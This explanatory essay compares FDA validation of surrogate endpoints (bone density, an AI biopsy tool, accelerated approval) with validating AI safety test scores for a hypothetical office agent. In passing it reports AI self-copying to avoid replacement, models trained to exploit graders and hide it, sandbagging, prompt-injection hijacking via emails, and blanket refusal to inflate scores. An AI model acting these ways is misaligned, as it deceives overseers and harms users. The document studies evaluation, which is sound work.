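Both values of R-squared, the share of the variation in fracture effects that density accounts for, are above 0.65, which IFP describes as a common benchmark for strong surrogacy. Kim and Prasad (2016), in *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points*, use a stricter benchmark, calling a correlation high only if it is at least 0.85, which is an R-squared of about 0.72. Density is just above that cutoff for spinal fractures and just below it for clinical ones. The confidence intervals matter more than either cutoff, because they extend down to about one third. Although the data cover 160,000 patients, each trial counts as only one data point in this analysis.

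The bottom row gives the surrogate threshold effect. If density falls by 1% on placebo and rises by 2% on a new drug, the gain is 3 points, which exceeds both thresholds. A drug that only just reaches the threshold would still have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of failing to reduce fractures, even if the statistical model is right. In the *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), a filing by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), SABRE's organisers had suggested that the chance of a correct prediction should perhaps be higher, at 99.9%, and that a gain of 4 to 5 points might come close to certainty.

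The fluoride trial had shown that a drug can make bone denser but weaker, so the team also had to ask whether its results would hold for new kinds of drug. Most of the trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Only two trials of other kinds of drug had 24-month data, and both fell on the line. With 12-month scans, Vilaca and colleagues could include five such trials. One of the drugs in these trials, romosozumab, raised density by about 6% in a year, much more than the rest, and its fracture results still fell within the predicted range. This is encouraging, but it isn't out-of-sample evidence, because the team used romosozumab's own trial to calculate that range. There were also too few trials of these other kinds of drug to analyse separately, and R-squared was lower at 12 months (0.59 for spinal fractures and 0.46 for clinical ones).

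On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured with a standard X-ray scan. Companies may measure this change instead of counting fractures in phase 3 trials, the large trials that come before approval, for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture. The qualification doesn't cover men, spine scans or results at 12 months. The FDA didn't specify a minimum gain in bone density in its announcement.

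### What a smaller trial can miss

Odanacatib was one of the two drugs whose results fell on SABRE's line. It increased bone density and reduced fractures, as the model predicted. But Merck abandoned it after a 12-year program with more than 16,000 women because a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke.

A fracture trial follows so many people for so long that it will often detect side effects it wasn't designed to find, such as strokes, which bone density measurements can't reveal. If a drug causes a serious side effect in 1 patient in 1,000, there should be about eight cases in a trial that gives it to 8,000 people, but there is only a 39% chance of at least one case in a trial that gives it to 500. A regulator that accepts a cheaper measure loses this incidental evidence and may need to ask for some of it separately. The same would happen if a good score on 3,000 simulated tasks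 let a developer skip a long pilot with real clients.

### Why it took so long

SABRE spent most of its first five years collecting data. About 15 companies had run the major trials, and many datasets had changed hands through mergers or licensing deals, so the team first had to find out who owned each one. Companies were generally willing to share, but each transfer needed its own legal agreement.

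The project ran for more than a decade on roughly $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of one fracture trial. Some of the money came from the National Dairy Council. The leaders did the work alongside teaching, research and seeing patients, and one of them, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard, called it "a passion project". IFP argues that funding was scarce because a qualified measure is a public good. Every company that develops an osteoporosis drug can use it, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay.

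The FDA was also slow. IFP dates SABRE's letter of intent to 2018, while FNIH's filing refers to an original letter in 2016, before the new process existed. In March 2024 the agency promised a decision by January 2025, and it missed that date by almost a year.

Other applicants have had similar trouble. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, examined the 61 projects that the program had accepted by July 2025. Half were still at the first stage. Eight had reached qualification, all reviewed under the older process, and none was a surrogate endpoint. The FDA aims to review a letter in three months and a plan in six, but the median reviews took 6 and 14 months. For surrogate endpoints, applicants took a median of 47 months between those reviews to write the plan. These medians add up to more than five years before an applicant can submit the final package. The FDA aims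 to review that package in ten months, but it took 23 to review GLDH's.

Three rulings at the end of 2025, including those on GLDH and bone density, brought the total to 11. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, the program has no dedicated funding, and reviews stall when the FDA's specialists are unavailable. The agency and the industry have drafted terms for the next agreement on drug company fees, and those terms might help.

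In July 2025, the FDA allowed Entera Bio to use bone density as the endpoint in its phase 3 trials without waiting for the ruling. IFP welcomes this for patients but argues that it defeats the purpose of the program, which was meant to replace private negotiations with one public decision. The FDA had received SABRE's evidence long before, so making Entera wait for a late ruling would have been hard to defend. But if a company can get the same permission privately, it has even less reason to help pay for public qualification. An AI regulator would face the same problem, since a developer with a model ready for launch will want an answer about its own metric, not a five-year project on everyone's behalf.

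SABRE could at least draw on decades of trials that recorded both the proxy and the outcome for the same people. A similar study of office agents would need test scores and records of damage for many agents from competing developers.

### An AI tool that reads liver biopsies

In the third ruling of late 2025, on 8 December, the FDA (2025) qualified its first AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH, for trials in MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. Pathologists in these trials look at slices of liver under a microscope and score the fat, inflammation and scarring, but they often disagree. AIM-NASH proposes the scores. A pathologist then examines the whole slide alongside the tool's output, accepts or rejects each score, and remains fully responsible for the result.

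The FDA relied on studies in which pathologists who used the tool came about as close to an expert panel's consensus scores as pathologists working alone. PathAI (2025), which makes the tool and now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist, reports that it validated the tool on more than 1,400 biopsies and that the European Medicines Agency had qualified it earlier that year. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review of AI in medicine, describes the validation results more favourably than the FDA does. It reports that assisted scoring was more accurate than manual scoring for inflammation and for swollen, damaged cells, and no worse for fat and scarring.

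PathAI also advertises that the algorithm is "100% repeatable". That is useful when the same person would score a biopsy differently from one reading to the next, but a tool can give the same wrong score every time. Its accuracy has to be tested by comparison with experts, and even perfect agreement with them would not show that a patient whose biopsy looks better will avoid liver failure. Likewise, experts could confirm that the invented company's AI grader recognises unsafe actions, but this would not show that the 3,000 tasks resemble real office work.

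Qualification took five years. Michael Montalto, who helped take the tool through the process at PathAI, complained of long gaps between stages and of not knowing what validation the FDA would accept. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, proposes that the agency first qualify the measurement method for everyone, and that each company then show that it suits a particular disease. For AI metrics, this might mean validating a grader once and then asking each developer to justify its own tasks and threshold.

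In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on how to judge the credibility of AI models that have not gone through qualification, meaning how far a model's output can be trusted for a given use. It applies to models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question and the context of use, assesses the risk, plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. An AI grader whose count of 0 unsafe actions is the main argument for release should therefore have much stronger evidence behind it than one that only picks out transcripts for people to read. A company whose model falls short can run more tests, add other evidence so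 that the decision depends less on the model, or narrow the context of use.

### Approval on a "reasonably likely" proxy

Most surrogates never go through qualification. Companies negotiate their use drug by drug, under two legal standards given in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. A surrogate that "is known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for serious diseases. The company must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail.

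The FDA can interpret "reasonably likely" loosely. In 2021 it gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that FDA statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the main trials, and that an advisory committee had recommended against approval. Companies treat inclusion in the FDA's table of surrogates as acceptance. The Federation criticises the table because it lists more than 200 surrogates without giving the strength of the evidence for any of them.

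The standard for traditional approval isn't always stricter in practice. Kim and Prasad followed up 55 cancer drug approvals from 2009 to 2014 that were based on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage, looking for later evidence that patients lived longer.

| | Longer survival | No longer survival | No survival results yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated (25) | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Traditional (30) | 4 | 12 | 14 |
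| All (55) | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Only 18% had shown longer survival, but follow-up was short, since the newest approvals were less than two years old when the study came out. Over half had no survival results, so the failure rate remains unknown. For 25 of the 55, Kim and Prasad found no published analysis of whether the surrogate was linked to survival. The FDA has since done more of these analyses itself. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Walia, Haslam and Prasad, 2022) found 15 by the agency, only one of which reported a strong link with survival.

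The record is somewhat better over a longer period. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 (33%) showed longer survival, and 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life showed an improvement. These figures appear to exclude drugs that companies later withdrew, though including them made little difference to the trials' ratings on a standard scale of clinical benefit.

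One objection to all these counts is that survival trials can miss a real benefit. If patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, both groups may live equally long. Kim and Prasad looked for such switching and found it in 4 of the 10 cases with a survival benefit and 8 of the 15 without one. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't settle whether switching hid a benefit.

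A more basic problem is that confirmatory trials often use surrogate endpoints too. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval and found that, for 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate endpoint. Such a trial can show that the first result wasn't due to chance, but not that patients live longer or feel better. Trials also become harder to run after approval, because patients who can already get the drug are reluctant to risk being assigned to the comparison group. Withdrawing approval also takes time. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. It began to withdraw that approval in 2010, after further trials found no survival benefit, and the process took almost another year.

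Defenders of accelerated approval reply that waiting for survival data also leads to deaths. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied early access for patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. They examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and looked for survival results up to November 2024, about four years after the last approvals. An estimated 178,708 patients received these drugs before the FDA gave full approval or the companies withdrew them. Of these patients, 45.3% took a drug for a use that prolonged survival, and 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn. The 45.3% figure is higher than in the other studies partly because it counts patients, so a few widely used drugs that prolong survival can raise it a lot.

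By their model, early access added 76,164 years of life, or about 11 months for each patient whose drug worked. That is a serious argument against making everyone wait, but the total doesn't subtract any harm from the other drugs. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of it, and nobody could have been sure in advance which three. Faster confirmatory trials that measured survival would have kept most of this gain, and fewer people would have taken drugs that did nothing for them. The argument against waiting is also especially strong when the patient who takes the risk may die while waiting. The office agent's clients would rarely be in that position if a regulator had to decide whether to accept its score provisionally.

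## Does the score measure safety or something else?

Without records like SABRE's for office agents, a regulator has to judge construct validity (whether a score reflects the property it stands for) less directly. It can ask whether the 3,000 tasks cover the harms the company claims to have tested for, and whether the score agrees with other measures of unsafe behaviour. It can also ask whether the score mostly reflects something else, such as general ability, and whether agents known to be unsafe score worse than safe ones.

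Psychologists have long asked whether their own tests measure what they are meant to measure. Most of the large studies that apply this question to AI safety tests date from 2026, and their results reflect poorly on the tests.

### Do the tasks cover the claimed harms?

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 (38%) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. In the rest, "harmful" may mean little more than what the designers had in mind. Only 72 of the 210 (34%) listed the risks they left out.

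A further 143 (68%) relied on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. That format is suitable for testing how a model answers a question about explosives, but not for testing an agent that works for hours. Such an agent can leak a client's secrets through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own, such as opening a file, copying a paragraph and sending an email.

Benchmarks also cover some risks much more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's list of risky model capabilities and tendencies. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination and 31% concerned reliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis looked only at public benchmarks. Developers have private tests for some of these capabilities,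 but outsiders can't easily check them.

In many tests, the model reads about a situation and says what it would do. In an example from *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), the model reads that it works inside an AI company, that a successor will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then says whether it will. A real agent would come across the same news among messages about lunch plans, products and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would suggest that it copy itself, and it would have to plan and carry out many steps to do so. It would also run inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and planning instructions and changes how it behaves.

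Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In another experiment they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They concede that this evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a developer who wants to release an agent based on questionnaire answers should have to show that those answers predict what the agent does.

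The invented company avoids this problem because it let its agent act, but it may have a simpler one. In one agent benchmark that Caban discusses, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. On the company's metric, such an agent would get a perfect 0 in 3,000. The regulator should ask how many tasks the company's agent finished. If it finished 900 and gave up early on the others, the clean record is much less impressive.

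### Do different tests of the same thing agree?

If two tests both measure refusal, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 covering seven safety concepts and 17 covering four kinds of capability, and compared the rankings using rank correlation. This is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

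After researchers set aside eight benchmarks with formatting problems or too little spread in scores, capability tests of the same concept agreed fairly consistently, but safety tests often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore run several "refusal" tests and publish only the one on which its model scores best.

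Desai and colleagues tried to predict how well two benchmarks would agree from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text with an AI judge. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.28 compared with 0.14). When they distinguished only between AI-judged tests and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted better agreement. So if the office agent also does well on a second AI-judged test, the two results may agree because an AI graded both. A program that checks which files changed would be a better second measure, as would people reading the logs.

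Desai and colleagues acknowledge that even sound benchmarks may agree only weakly if a concept like bias covers several things that aren't correlated. All their benchmarks used single exchanges, so the study doesn't show how well tests of agents agree.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the traits underlying scores on eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete results. A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models. Three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure refusal of harmful requests, were closely correlated (0.89). But Do-Not-Answer, another refusal test, grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

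The three traits may also partly reflect how the tests were graded. A language model graded every test in the refusal group, while both tests in the contextual harm group used string matching, a search for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the traits summarize a statistical pattern and are not necessarily validated constructs.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours and found a general alignment factor: models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. Self-preservation was the notable exception. If this result holds up, a single alignment score would be easier to defend. But the scenarios all came from one project and AI graders scored them, so the shared method may explain some of the correlation.

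Agreement between the grader and people needs checking too, and the obvious statistic is misleading when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose the company's AI grader and a human expert each mark 20 of 1,000 transcripts as unsafe, but only 5 transcripts are on both lists. They agree on 970 of the 1,000, or 97%. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

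Corrected for chance, the grader's agreement is 1 − (3.00% ÷ 3.92%), or about 0.23. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 when a score decides deployment, so this grader would fall far short despite its 97% raw agreement. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance.

### Is "harmful refusal" one trait?

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, averages several datasets into one safety score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether the part about refusing dangerous requests measures a single trait. Four datasets could plausibly measure one. On three of them, the models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which leaves very little difference between models to study. That left HarmBench, with results for 81 models on 398 requests.

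If one trait lies behind the HarmBench score, one number per model should be enough to predict which requests it refuses, after allowing for the requests themselves. A standard formula from educational testing is

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is how hard the request is to pass, and a is how sharply the request separates strict models from lax ones. Stewart and colleagues held back 20% of the responses and tried to predict them. They did this with one θ per model and then with three: one for direct requests, one for requests embedded in a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

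The three-trait version predicted the results better, giving the actual results a typical probability of about 77%, compared with about 72% for the best one-trait version. (These are geometric averages, converted from the published prediction errors.) Copyright stood out most, probably because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training. A model that never did so can pass without refusing anything. With the copyright requests removed, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions, but by only about one percentage point.

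The mixture also affects comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal and found 13 requests that the two companies' models still passed at different rates. When they matched the models separately on each type of request, of which there were three, only one remained. They caution that the second matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers. Even so, a buyer who compared only the totals couldn't tell whether a higher score meant better refusals of cyberattack requests or fewer memorised books.

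### Does the score mostly reflect general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this question in *Safetywashing* (2024), when models were much weaker. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety tests. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer result.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
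|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (answers that people prefer) | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harm and power-seeking in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −0.67 |

A developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score on the ETHICS benchmark as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. But sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

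Later work shows how much these correlations depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure among the original 21 models. Among 19 models added in July 2026, the correlation was 0.07, and among all 40 it was −0.16. Models of similar capability also had different safety scores depending on who had developed them. A developer can't rely on a correlation from 2024 to show whether its safety test is really a measure of capability for current models.

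The problem persists, though. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. One of them, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

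A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with ability. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could do more harm if misused. If the office agent deletes fewer files because it understands instructions better, its clients benefit. But such a score gives little evidence about whether the agent will break a rule when doing so would help it finish the job, and a more capable successor might break more rules. To separate ability from the tendency to follow rules, the company should compare its agent with others of similar ability.

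### Does the test catch models known to be unsafe?

Researchers sometimes make a model misbehave on purpose to see whether a test detects it. Such a model is called a model organism. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest assuming at first that the test can't detect the dangerous tendency at all. The developer then has to disprove this with a varied set of unsafe models, including some that became unsafe unintentionally.

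*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour. To check the tests, Anthropic instructed Claude models to show ten different quirks and compared them with the ordinary version. It reports that the tests distinguished the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and staff who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. The test was probably right about that quirk, and the ordinary model was a poor choice of "safe" comparison.

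How the developer makes the unsafe model matters a great deal. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave misaligned answers to a multiple-choice test less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. This confirms that GPT-5.2 and the test's designers agree on which answers are bad. It provides almost no evidence about whether the test would detect a model that has bad tendencies and knows which answers look good. The test also gave higher misalignment rates for models that had become misaligned through training on narrow examples of harmful behaviour, which is better evidence that it measures misalignment.

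Concealed misbehaviour is harder to test for than overt misbehaviour, so a metric that has been shown to catch only the overt kind may still miss the concealed kind. Anthropic researchers trained a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that the model hid this objective from automated red-teaming, in which software tries to provoke bad behaviour. In a separate study, Anthropic found that its pre-release audit could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly.

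The LessWrong post *your model organisms might be fried* reports that several existing deliberately altered models follow instructions less well than the models they came from and have less coherent preferences, and that some repeat their training data unprompted. This general damage is another weakness of such models, because a test might detect it instead of the dangerous tendency. One remedy is to add a control model given a similar amount of extra training on something harmless.

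The office agent's developer could train versions with deliberate faults, such as one that uses any passwords it finds and another that deletes files without asking. An outsider should choose some of the faults, so that the developer can't tailor its tasks to them. If the version trained to use passwords also scores 0 in 3,000, then either the tasks give it no opportunity to do so or the grader doesn't notice when it does, and the original agent's 0 is no evidence about whether it uses passwords it finds.

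### How an average can hide a dangerous component

Suppose the company replaces its single rate with an index of four tests, each scored out of 100 and weighted equally.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Respects permissions | 100 | 80 |
| Keeps client data private | 100 | 80 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 100 | 80 |
| Resists instructions planted in emails | 30 | 80 |
| Index | 82.5 | 80 |

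Agent A wins, although an outsider who plants instructions in an email can hijack it 70% of the time. Changing the weights won't solve this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that every weighted average has the same flaw. If the critical test has weight w, a system that scores 0 on it and full marks on everything else totals 1 − w. That system beats one that scores b on every test whenever b is less than 1 − w. With a weight of 10%, a system that fails the critical test completely gets 90 out of 100 and beats one that scores 89 on every test.

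*DeepSight* (2026) ranked 14 models by their average score on tests of severe risks. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result on the test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and the worst on two other tests, including one of knowledge useful for building weapons.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that an index of refusals also depends on the mix of requests. If 900 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a model that answers everything is right 90% of the time and one that refuses everything is right 10%. If 900 are harmful, the figures are reversed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that if most of the tests in an index reward refusal, a developer can raise the average by making its model refuse indiscriminately.

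Some indices mix in capability on purpose. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project built around the EU's Code of Practice, lets users combine a safety score s with a capability score c:

combined score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model has a safety score (s) of 90 and a capability score (c) of 60, while a weak model has s = 60 and c = 10. If capability is given no weight (w = 0), the strong model leads by 90 to 60. With w = 0.5, the weak model leads by 73 to 60. There is a good argument for counting capability, since a more capable model can do more damage, but whoever sets w decides which model looks safer. The dashboard also has a "worst-case" setting, which takes the lowest score on each item and then averages those scores across items, so the average can still hide a disastrous result on one item.

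A regulator can avoid most of this by setting a minimum score for each critical component and using the average, if at all, only to rank systems that meet every minimum. With a minimum of 75 on each test, Agent A fails and Agent B passes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and company disclosure separately.

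### What an imperfect test can still establish

Developers could fairly reply that no test would pass all these checks, and that a regulator that rejects imperfect tests will have to decide with less information. Even the critics mostly agree that the tests have some value. Caban says that evaluations of agents are less valid than people assume but not worthless, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can be good enough for a rough overall ranking.

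*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that results on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, after an adjustment for general knowledge. Regulators should hope to see this kind of agreement, because ability can't easily explain it.

Bad results are also easier to interpret than good ones. If the office agent wipes a shared drive in the fake firm, the company has a problem to fix, even if the tasks are a poor sample of office work. A clean result supports release only to the extent that the test would have caught an unsafe agent. It is therefore sensible to act on bad results from a half-validated metric and to narrow the claims that depend on good ones. For example, the results may support the claim that the agent "did not delete files without permission in 3,000 short tasks" but not the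 claim that it is "safe for office work".

### The validity evidence to submit

For the office agent, the company should send the regulator at least the following evidence along with the score.

| Evidence | Result that should count against the metric |
|---|---|
| A list of foreseeable harms, with the tasks that test for each and the harms left out | A serious harm has no tasks, or only questions about what the agent would do |
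| Completion rates, and the score of an agent that does nothing | The idle agent scores as well as the real one |
| Agreement between the AI grader and people on the same transcripts, corrected for chance | Alpha below 0.80 |
| Results for several agents on this test and on another with a different scoring method | The two tests rank the agents in unrelated orders |
| The correlation with general ability among current agents | Differences in score vanish among agents of similar ability |
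| Results for deliberately unsafe agents, some with faults chosen by an outsider | An unsafe agent scores about as well as the original |
| Every component of an index, with its weight and minimum | The total is high but a critical component is below its minimum |

Comparing models is the most expensive part. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing time on a high-end Nvidia chip, which a large developer can easily afford. They have published their data, so the designer of a new chat test can run the test on some of the same 53 models and compare the rankings at fairly low cost. The office agent's developer does not have such a collection, and would have to run competitors' agents through the tasks or persuade those competitors to share results.

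## How many clean test results are enough?

Even if the company's tasks cover the right harms and catch agents known to be unsafe, its 0 in 3,000 could still be luck. Suppose the agent's true rate of unsafe actions is *p* per task, and each task is an independent trial. The chance that all 3,000 tasks come out clean is (1 − p)^3000. At a true rate of 1%, this is practically zero, so a clean run rules out 1%. At 1 in 10,000, a clean run would happen 74% of the time, so it can't rule that out. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

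(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

For *n* clean trials, this 95% upper limit is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications. Drug-safety staff also use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

The company has therefore only just met its threshold of 1 in 1,000, since it needed 2,995 clean tasks and ran 3,000. The limit means that an agent with a rate of 0.1% or more would get through the test cleanly at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%. The agent may be much safer than that, but the test can't show it. If clients give it ten million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 unsafe actions daily. To get the limit down to 10 a day, the company would need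 about three million clean tasks.

### Sixty scenarios, fifty runs each

Now suppose the regulator asks where the 3,000 tasks came from. It turns out that the engineers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each one 50 times, changing only names and dates. An agent that handles an invoice properly once will probably do so the next time, so 50 runs of one scenario reveal less than 50 different scenarios would. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

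effective sample = 3,000 ÷ (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 508

Here 0.1 is the assumed correlation between runs of the same scenario, where 0 means the runs are unrelated and 1 means they always have the same result. With 508 tasks, the upper limit is about 0.6%, six times the original figure.

That is an approximation, because the adjustment was designed for the uncertainty of an average, not for the chance of a clean run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls it a "first-order heuristic" and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between scenarios. With the same inputs, that model gives a limit of about 0.3%. Under either method, the company can no longer claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If each scenario gave the same result every time it was run, the company would effectively have 60 trials and a limit of about 5%.

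The company can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare. It would need results from an earlier version that sometimes failed. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. This suggests that 0.1 is too low, although they measured correct answers, and rare unsafe actions may follow a different pattern.

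Writing more scenarios fixes this. With 1,500 scenarios run twice each and the same correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is about 2,700 and the limit falls back to about 0.11%.

Published results often leave out the information readers need to make this adjustment. Kaur gives an old example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users needed the rate per response because they receive individual responses.

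### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The limits of 0.1% and 0.6% can both be reasonable because they apply to different sets of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar items that the test could have included.

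For the office agent, 0.1% is a fair limit on the average rate across the 60 scenarios themselves, and more repeats would lower it further. The 0.6% is a rough limit for all the scenarios that the engineers might have written in the same style. Repeats help little there, because the main uncertainty is which 60 they happened to write. A release decision needs at least the second kind of limit. (Whether scenarios in that style resemble real office work is a separate problem.)

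Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of test items, than for accuracy on a benchmark's own items. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A regulator who compares two agents' scores could easily assume that a significant difference on the benchmark also holds for the wider population.

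They recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and split the variation in results into two parts: differences between questions, and inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the AI models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results differed more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore learn relatively little from repeating a table question. Mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. They would not help with the office agent's score, because a record with no failures contains no variation to split.

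### One clean run out of ten

If the agent's true rate is 0.1%, a run of 3,000 independent tasks has a 5% chance of coming out clean. If the company makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If a company repeats a test and reports only the clean attempt, its account of that run would be true, but regulators couldn't tell its submission from one by a company that tried once. This can happen without bad faith. An engineer might discard a run because the simulated email server crashed, then reword the agent's instructions, then switch to a newer grader, each time for a plausible reason.

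Developers have done something similar on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having people vote between two answers, let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. In simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) recounts that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. It also explains that outsiders can't simply correct for this practice, because the right correction depends on how many variants there were and how closely their scores were correlated, and the company keeps both private.

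If the regulator knows there were ten attempts, it can require around 5,300 clean tasks per attempt to keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5%. But it would learn far more by asking for all ten results than from one lucky run with no unsafe actions. At a true rate of 0.1%, ten runs of 3,000 tasks would produce about 30 unsafe actions. A count of exactly 30 would put the rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.14%.

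### Failures that the grader missed

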